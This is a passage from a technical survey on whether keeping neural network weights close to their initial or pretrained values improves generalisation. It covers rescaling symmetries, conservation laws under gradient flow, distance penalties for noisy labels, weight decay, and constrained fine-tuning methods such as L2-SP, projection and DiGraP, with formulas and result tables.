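$$\lambda^2=\sqrt{\frac{a^2+\sigma^2}{w^2+\sigma^2}}$$

At (0.2, 20) with σ = 0.03, λ is about 0.1, which brings the weights back to almost exactly (2, 2). If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, the part of the divergence due to the size of the weights falls from 200 to 4.

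They tested the method on fully connected networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million parameters, trained on MNIST, and on a convolutional network with 5.2 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. The divergence typically fell to about a quarter of its original value. The bounds roughly halved, as expected, since the gap term grows as the square root of the divergence, and some vacuous bounds became non-vacuous. Ordinary training, without deliberate rescaling, had ended at weights whose divergence was about four times that of a copy that computes the same function.

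These results concern the size of the weights, because the prior was centred on zero. A PAC-Bayes bound depends on distance from the initial weights when the prior is centred on them, but the proof that the best rescaling is unique does not cover such a prior. Removing rescalings does not always shorten other distances either. In an example from Rouchouse and colleagues, the entries of the weights (3, 3) and (0, 0) differ by 6 in total, while their path products and signs differ by 11.

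### Whether real training runs wander among rescalings

Those who use distance can reply that people don't multiply some of a network's weights by ten after training it. Training starts from a known scale, and gradient descent determines which of the equivalent sets of weights it reaches.

Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved that under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the squared length of each hidden unit's incoming weights minus the squared length of its outgoing weights never changes. In the one-unit example, the gradient is (aw − 4)w for a and (aw − 4)a for w, so a² and w² change at the same rate. A run from (1, 1) therefore keeps the two weights equal and must end at (2, 2), the perfect fit closest to the start, rather than at (0.2, 20).

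In a network with one hidden layer, gradient flow conserves the difference between the squared lengths of each unit's incoming and outgoing weights. This rule picks out one of the rescaled copies of a unit that compute the same function. Scaling up the incoming weights and scaling down the outgoing ones always increases the difference, so only one scale matches its initial value. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) shows that gradient flow has no other independent conserved quantities in such networks.

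Real training uses finite steps, which break the rule, but usually not by much. Du and colleagues trained a three-layer network for 10,000 steps from small initial weights of matched size. The squared lengths of the layers grew to 42.90, 43.76 and 43.68, still within about 2% of each other.

In *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability*, Medeiros (2026) found that the total drift in small ReLU networks grows roughly as the learning rate to the power 1.1 to 1.6, so a learning rate ten times smaller cuts the drift by a factor of 13 to 40.

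Large learning rates break the rule more, but in a helpful direction. In *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026) studied the same two-weight model with steps large enough to make the weights oscillate. Using an equation for the average path, they showed that the oscillations push the two weights towards equal size. At learning rate η, gradient descent also cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 2/η. The curvature at (0.2, 20) is 400, so a run with a learning rate above 0.005 cannot end there.

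The reply works only for runs that start at the same scale. The starts (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) compute the same function, and gradient flow takes both to weights whose product is 4. The first run ends at (2, 2), a distance of 1.41 from its start, and the second at about (0.40, 10.01), a distance of 0.30. By rescaling the initial weights without changing the starting function, Lebeurrier and colleagues reached the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 1.5 times fewer passes through the data. They also note that badly unbalanced starts can make training and generalisation arbitrarily poor.

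The rule also depends on the optimiser. Du and colleagues left adaptive methods as an open question, and *Keep the Momentum* (2024) later extended the theory to momentum and to some optimisers that measure the size of a step differently. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) derives how such quantities change under weight decay, momentum and finite steps. Its predictions matched experiments on large networks, including predictions for 12,751 combinations of weights in one image network, so the scales drift predictably.

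Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, compared distance between weights with distance between functions. They measured the distance between two networks' functions as the typical difference between their outputs on the same images. Three convolutional networks with different random starts, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, began with almost the same function. At first their functions changed in the same way, while their weights moved further apart.

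Within a single run on CIFAR-10, the distance of the weights from initialisation rose together with the change in the function. A given movement of the weights changed the function more early in training than later, and the ratio between the two settled only when the test error stopped falling. From one pass through the data to the next, the distance the weights moved and the change in the function were negatively correlated for most of training. Equal distances from initialisation at different stages of a run, or in different runs, therefore need not mean equal changes in the function.

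Defenders of sharpness give the same reply to Dinh and colleagues. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) accepts that one can construct misleading minima, but argues that sharpness still correlates strongly with test error at the minima found in practice, citing the experiment by Jiang and colleagues. In that experiment, however, the networks whose weights had moved further usually had smaller generalisation gaps, even though nobody had rescaled them after training.

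## Does forcing the weights to stay close improve generalisation?

Distance and the generalisation gap can both change without either affecting the other, as may happen when only dropout varies. An experimenter can test whether distance itself matters by training the same network twice on the same data with the same settings, adding a rule the second time that keeps the weights near their initial values. If the gap then shrinks, the other settings cannot be the reason, because they did not change.

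Jiang and colleagues considered testing generalisation measures by adding them to the loss as penalties, but chose to study correlations instead, for two reasons. First, a penalty changes the loss and can make training harder. If the optimiser then fails to reduce the measure, the experiment doesn't show whether the measure affects generalisation. Second, SGD is already biased towards some solutions, and this bias can't be switched off. If SGD keeps the weights close to their initial values without a penalty, adding one may change little even if distance matters a lot for generalisation.

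Both problems arise when the penalty doesn't help. A penalty that does shrink the gap between training and test error may do so only by stopping the network from fitting its training set, so the test error matters as much as the gap.

### Wrong labels and a random start

The distance theory most clearly predicts a benefit when some labels are wrong, because fitting wrong labels takes the weights further from their start. Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, trained networks to minimise

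$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(f_w(x_i)-\tilde y_i\big)^2+\frac{\mu}{2}\,\|w-w_0\|^2$$

where ỹ_i is the label of example i, right or wrong, and μ is the strength of the penalty.

If the network is wide enough to be nearly linear in its weights, the effect has an exact formula. Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ_i, training fits only a fraction λ_i/(λ_i + μ) of the residual. In the earlier example of two almost identical inputs, the eigenvalues were 4 and 0.04. With μ = 0.4, the network fits 91% of what the two labels have in common but only 9% of the difference between them. For a residual of length one along either eigenvector, the weights now move 0.45, instead of 0.5 and 5. A wrong label usually makes an example's label differ from those of similar examples, and the network now barely fits most of that difference.

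Hu and colleagues derived a guarantee from this for tasks with two classes, where each label is wrong with probability p, less than one half. Leaving out terms that vanish as the training set grows, the error on new, correctly labelled data is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mu}+O(1)}{2}\sqrt{\frac{y^\top K^{-1}y}{m}}\;+\;\frac{1}{1-2p}\,O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{p}{\mu}}\right)$$

Here y is the vector of correct labels, which the algorithm never sees. The bound of Arora and colleagues, for training without a penalty, uses the noisy labels instead, and it stops shrinking as m grows if a fixed share of them is wrong. A larger μ reduces the second term and raises the first. If μ grows slowly with m, both terms can go to zero, provided that yᵀK⁻¹y grows much more slowly than m. The factor 1/(1 − 2p) is 1.7 when 20% of the labels are wrong and 10 when 45% are.

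Hu and colleagues tested the penalty on two such tasks. In one, a network with a hidden layer of 10,000 units had to distinguish the digits 5 and 8. In the other, an 11-layer convolutional network had to distinguish airplanes from automobiles, with 20% of the labels wrong. Ordinary training overfitted the wrong labels. The penalty kept the weights closer to their starting values and gave a lower test error, so the optimisation did not fail in the way Jiang and colleagues feared. But stopping ordinary training at the best moment worked about as well. A possible explanation, based on the formula, is that stopping early also leaves the patterns with small eigenvalues mostly unfitted.

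Hu and colleagues trained a 34-layer residual network on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 with a substitute for the distance penalty. They gave each training example its own trainable number, which they added to the network's output during training and discarded afterwards. This number can make up the difference between the network's output and a wrong label, so the network need not fit that label. They proved that with this substitute, the weights of a very wide network trained by full-batch gradient descent follow exactly the same path as with the distance penalty. The table gives test accuracies with squared loss.

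| Wrong labels | Ordinary training, stopped at the best moment | With an extra number per example, at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| 20% | 90.0% | 92.3% |
| 40% | 85.9% | 88.9% |
| 60% | 78.7% | 83.9% |

With correct labels, the difference is no larger than the variation between runs. With wrong labels, the gains are real, but they are not evidence about the effect of distance. Hu and colleagues note that this network was probably not in the lazy regime. They also trained it with ordinary weight decay, which at their settings would by itself shrink the contribution of the initial weights to less than a ten-millionth of its original size. The extra numbers therefore helped a network that kept almost nothing of its initial weights.

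### Pulling towards zero instead

Weight decay has the same form as the distance penalty, with zero in place of w₀. It pulls the weights of a randomly initialised network away from their starting values, so if generalisation depended on staying close to those values, weight decay should harm it.

It often helps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) trained language models from scratch with many passes over only 100 million distinct tokens. Raising the weight decay well above the usual 0.1, and tuning the training length and learning rate with it, substantially lowered the validation loss of ordinary language models, to 3.42. The same weight decay also lowered the loss to 3.48 for models that learn by filling in masked words.

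Too much weight decay stops a network from learning. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks from random weights to recognise textures. On DTD, a collection of texture photographs in 47 classes, the network trained without weight decay had a test accuracy of 34.1% and a gap of 65.2 points between training and test accuracy. A decay strength of 0.1 cut the gap to 3.7 points but lowered test accuracy to 17.4%, and a strength of 1 lowered it to 2.5%, about the level of guessing. On a tenth of MinC-2500, a set of photographs of materials, however, a strength of 0.1 raised test accuracy from 33.9% to 41.6% and cut the gap from 31.4 to 17.5 points.

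Earlier experiments that controlled movement from a random start also suggest that keeping the weights close does not improve generalisation. Accuracy rose when Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer made every layer's weights rotate further from their initial direction. It fell when Chizat and colleagues scaled up the network's output to force lazy training, in which the weights barely move. On correctly labelled data, closeness has helped only in experiments that started from something better than random weights.

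### Staying near a pretrained network

*Fine-tuning* starts from a network that has already learned a related task, usually from far more data. It replaces the output layer with a randomly initialised one for the new classes and continues training on the new task.

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, pointed out that ordinary weight decay makes little sense here, because it pulls the weights away from values that are already useful. They proposed a penalty called L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point":

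$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|w-w_0\|^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|v\|^2$$

Here w denotes the weights taken from the pretrained network, w₀ their pretrained values, and v the weights of the new output layer. The weights in v still shrink towards zero because they have no useful starting values.

A residual network was fine-tuned for 9,000 steps on each task. It had been pretrained on Places 365, a large collection of scene photographs, for the indoor scenes task, and on ImageNet for the others. After fine-tuning, the old output layer was put back to measure how much accuracy the network had lost on its original task.

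| New task | Training images per class | Accuracy, weight decay | Accuracy, L2-SP | Loss on old task, weight decay | Loss on old task, L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 80 | 79.6% | 84.2% | 24.1 points | 5.3 points |
| Dog breeds | 100 | 81.4% | 85.1% | 14.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Caltech 256 (objects) | 30 | 81.5% | 83.5% | 15.4 points | 4.2 points |
| Caltech 256 (objects) | 60 | 85.3% | 86.4% | 16.9 points | 3.6 points |

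On Caltech 256, the gain was larger with fewer images. L2-SP also did better than weight decay with some of the early layers frozen.

Li and colleagues explain the gain by approximating the loss as a quadratic around its minimum. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature λ_i, the penalised weights end a fraction λ_i/(λ_i + α) of the way from their starting value to the best fit. Suppose the penalty strength α is 0.01. The weights then move 99% of the way in a direction with curvature 1, where the new images constrain them strongly, but only 9% of the way in a direction with curvature 0.001, where the new images barely constrain them.

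Ordinary weight decay replaces the starting value in this average with zero, so the network loses what it had learned in directions that the new task hardly tests. If the start is random, a penalty on distance from it preserves random values, which contain no information about the task. The same penalty can therefore be valuable in fine-tuning and useless in training from scratch.

The table compares two reference points, zero and the pretrained weights, so it does not isolate the effect of moving less. Some of the gain may also come from leaked test data. The dog photographs overlap with ImageNet, so the network may have been pretrained on some of the test images, and staying close to the pretrained weights would preserve whatever it had memorised of them.

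### Projecting the weights back into a ball

Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, avoided the overlapping datasets and based their method on a generalisation bound. They measure a layer's distance by the *maximum absolute row sum* (MARS), which is the largest sum of absolute changes in the incoming weights of any one unit.

Let Δ_j be a limit on the distance that layer j moves, and B_j a limit on the size of its weights, both measured in this way. For a loss with a slope of at most one, the main term of their bound is

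$$\frac{4\,c\,C\sqrt{\log(2d)}}{\sqrt m}\;\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{D}2B_j\Big)\sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{\Delta_j}{B_j}$$

for D layers, c classes and d input numbers, none larger than C. The proof removes one layer at a time. As in the linear case, only the change from the fixed starting values adds complexity.

The choice of distance matters for convolutional layers, which reuse the same small set of weights at every position in the image. In the full matrix for such a layer, the same weights appear in many rows, so its Euclidean length grows with the size of the image. A row sum counts each weight only once, so it does not grow with the image.

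The product over layers contains a factor of 2 for each layer, and for 101 layers these factors alone multiply to about 2.5 × 10³⁰. Gouk and colleagues computed the bounds for a small network trained on MNIST from a random start and found them all too loose to be useful, though the row-sum version was orders of magnitude tighter than the others.

The bound did suggest an algorithm, which keeps the weights inside a ball around their pretrained values throughout training:

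1. Take an ordinary training step, here with Adam.
2. For each unit, add up the absolute differences between its incoming weights and their pretrained values.
3. If the sum is larger than a chosen radius γ, multiply all the differences by γ divided by the sum. Otherwise leave the weights alone.

If γ is 0.2 and a unit's weights have moved by 0.5 in total, the third step multiplies the change in each weight by 0.4. A Euclidean version rescales the changes in a whole layer at once. Gouk and colleagues used one radius for all the pretrained layers and another for the new output layer, and chose both radii with 20 trials on validation data.

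They fine-tuned a 101-layer residual network, pretrained on ImageNet, on seven datasets. The table gives the average test accuracy over five runs.

| Dataset | Training images | No penalty | L2-SP | Euclidean projection | Row-sum projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 3,334 | 51.8% | 60.2% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Butterflies | 5,135 | 70.0% | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 76.7% | 83.1% | 86.9% | 87.4% |
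| Pets | 2,000 | 84.2% | 86.2% | 90.5% | 89.2% |
| Faces of public figures | 10,518 | 75.4% | 83.8% | 84.1% | 88.8% |
| Textures (DTD) | 1,880 | 66.2% | 69.9% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| Caltech 256 | 7,680 | 75.3% | 79.9% | 78.5% | 79.1% |

Row-sum projection beat unconstrained fine-tuning by 4 to 20 points, and it beat L2-SP on every dataset except Caltech 256. For a linear model with a convex loss, every penalty strength corresponds to some radius, so a penalty and a projection should search the same set of weights. Gouk and colleagues attribute the difference to when people stop training. They stop once accuracy levels off, while the training loss is still falling, so the penalty has not yet balanced the loss, whereas a projection enforces its limit at every step. In the pets experiment, many layers were exactly on the edge of the ball.

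On the pets dataset, the network underfit with a very small radius, did best with the tuned radius, and did slightly worse with a very large one. This is the pattern one would expect if distance controls capacity.

Two further results weaken the case that staying close to the pretrained weights causes the gains. *Label smoothing*, which trains the network to give slightly less confident answers and doesn't limit how far the weights move, ranked ahead of L2-SP on average for the 101-layer network, but well behind it for a smaller architecture. When Gouk and colleagues repeated an earlier study's experiments, with random crops and flips of the training images and with datasets that overlap ImageNet, projection lost almost all its advantage over L2-SP. On dog breeds, the row-sum projection reached 88.7% and L2-SP 88.3%. Gouk and colleagues suspect that when the datasets overlap, any method that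 stays near the pretrained network is good enough.

### Accuracy on the new task and on shifted data

Recent work on constrained fine-tuning is mostly about robustness. A network fine-tuned on photographs may lose some of its pretrained ability to recognise the same objects in drawings. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on the new task separately from accuracy on *shifted data*, which has the same classes but a different kind of image.

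In *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue that limiting how far the weights move ignores the direction in which they move. Their method, DiGraP, checks at each step whether the gradient would push a layer further from its pretrained weights. If so, it removes a share ω of the part of the gradient that would do this. The share starts at zero, so that the network can adapt at first, and training then adjusts it. This is equivalent to L2-SP with a strength that varies by layer and step.

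In one experiment, a 50-layer residual network was fine-tuned on photographs of 345 kinds of object and tested on new photographs and on sketches, paintings, infographics and clip art.

| Method | Accuracy on photographs | Average accuracy on the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Train only the new output layer | 73.0% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.0% | 34.5% |
| L2-SP | 81.5% | 36.2% |
| Row-sum penalty from Gouk and colleagues | 81.9% | 36.5% |
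| TPGM (a learned radius for each layer) | 82.7% | 36.9% |
| FTP (a faster version of TPGM) | 82.2% | 37.6% |
| DiGraP | 82.2% | 38.0% |
| Output layer first, then the whole network | 82.9% | 36.8% |

The five methods that limit distance changed accuracy on photographs by less than one point in either direction, and raised accuracy on the other images by 1.8 to 3.5 points. Freezing the pretrained weights gave the worst result in both columns. The method in the last row does not limit distance, but trains the new output layer before the rest so that a random output layer does not distort good features in the first steps. It did best on photographs and about as well as TPGM on the other images. So limiting distance may help partly by reducing that early distortion.

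People now adapt most large models with small add-ons such as LoRA. The size of the add-on is then the model's distance from its pretrained weights, so pulling the add-on towards zero pulls the model towards those weights. Huang and colleagues used this to apply DiGraP to PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures, and report that it improved on plain LoRA. They also found that methods with a hard limit on distance often held the model too tightly for it to learn the task. *LARGO* (2025) adds that TPGM's projections scale poorly to such add-ons. *MAPS* (2025) extends the approach to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, and sets how close each part must stay to its pretrained weights.

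Weight distance may also be the wrong thing to limit. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that methods which preserve a pretrained model's weights, features or output scores do not improve robustness for every architecture. Its own method limits how far the model's function changes on simulated shifted images, and it reports better accuracy on both the new task and shifted data across several versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. This agrees with the earlier finding that weight movements of equal size can change the function by very different amounts.

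### The same ball around a better centre

In the capacity argument for a linear model, the centre of a ball of weights does not affect its complexity, so a ball around random weights limits the generalisation gap as well as one of the same radius around pretrained weights. The starting point matters so much because it affects whether the ball contains a network that does the task.

Suppose the nearest good weights lie a distance of 10 from a random start and 1 from a pretrained one. With 1,000 examples, inputs of length one and a margin of 1, the complexity term of the bound is 0.63 for a ball of radius 10 around the random start and 0.06 for a ball of radius 1 around the pretrained one. PAC-Bayes bounds become tighter in the same way when the prior is trained on part of the data.

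Zhang and colleagues test this more directly in their texture experiments, because they report the gap as well as the accuracy. Without any pretraining, they set the initial weights of a convolutional network so that it computes the *scattering transform*, a fixed formula that summarises the texture of an image at several scales and orientations. They then fine-tuned the network with a penalty on distance from those weights. The table gives the results on the full training sets, with training accuracy calculated as test accuracy plus the gap.

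| Dataset | Penalty strength | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD | 0 | 91.2% | 43.3% | 48.0 points |
| DTD | 0.1 | 88.3% | 42.3% | 46.0 points |
| DTD | 1 | 83.4% | 40.8% | 42.6 points |
| DTD | Initial weights frozen | 49.3% | 35.4% | 13.9 points |
| MinC-2500 | 0 | 77.4% | 57.2% | 20.2 points |
| MinC-2500 | 0.1 | 58.5% | 53.3% | 5.2 points |
| MinC-2500 | 1 | 53.1% | 50.0% | 3.0 points |
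| MinC-2500 | Initial weights frozen | 40.9% | 40.6% | 0.4 points |

Forcing the weights to stay closer reduced the gap between training and test accuracy here, but training accuracy fell by more than the gap did, so the network got worse at recognising new images. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, the strongest penalty did not reduce the gap. No penalty raised test accuracy by as much as one point on any of the four datasets, at any training-set size. A better start helped much more. On DTD, starting from the scattering weights instead of random ones raised test accuracy by 9 points without any penalty.

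In another experiment, the network started from random weights, and a penalty pulled it towards the scattering weights. It was more accurate than without the penalty, even though the pull drew the weights away from where they started. On DTD, its gap was larger than that of the network that started at the scattering weights and stayed near them. A good reference point therefore improved accuracy here, but the gap was smaller when the weights also stayed close to their start.

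An earlier study found less benefit from pulling weights towards their pretrained values. Li and colleagues describe work by Grachten and Chacón, who restarted a pretrained image network from random weights and penalised its distance from the pretrained ones. The network behaved much like one trained from scratch. With a convex loss, the starting point would not have mattered, and the network would have ended at the same weights as fine-tuning with L2-SP. In a deep network, the penalty alone did not recover what the pretrained weights had contained.
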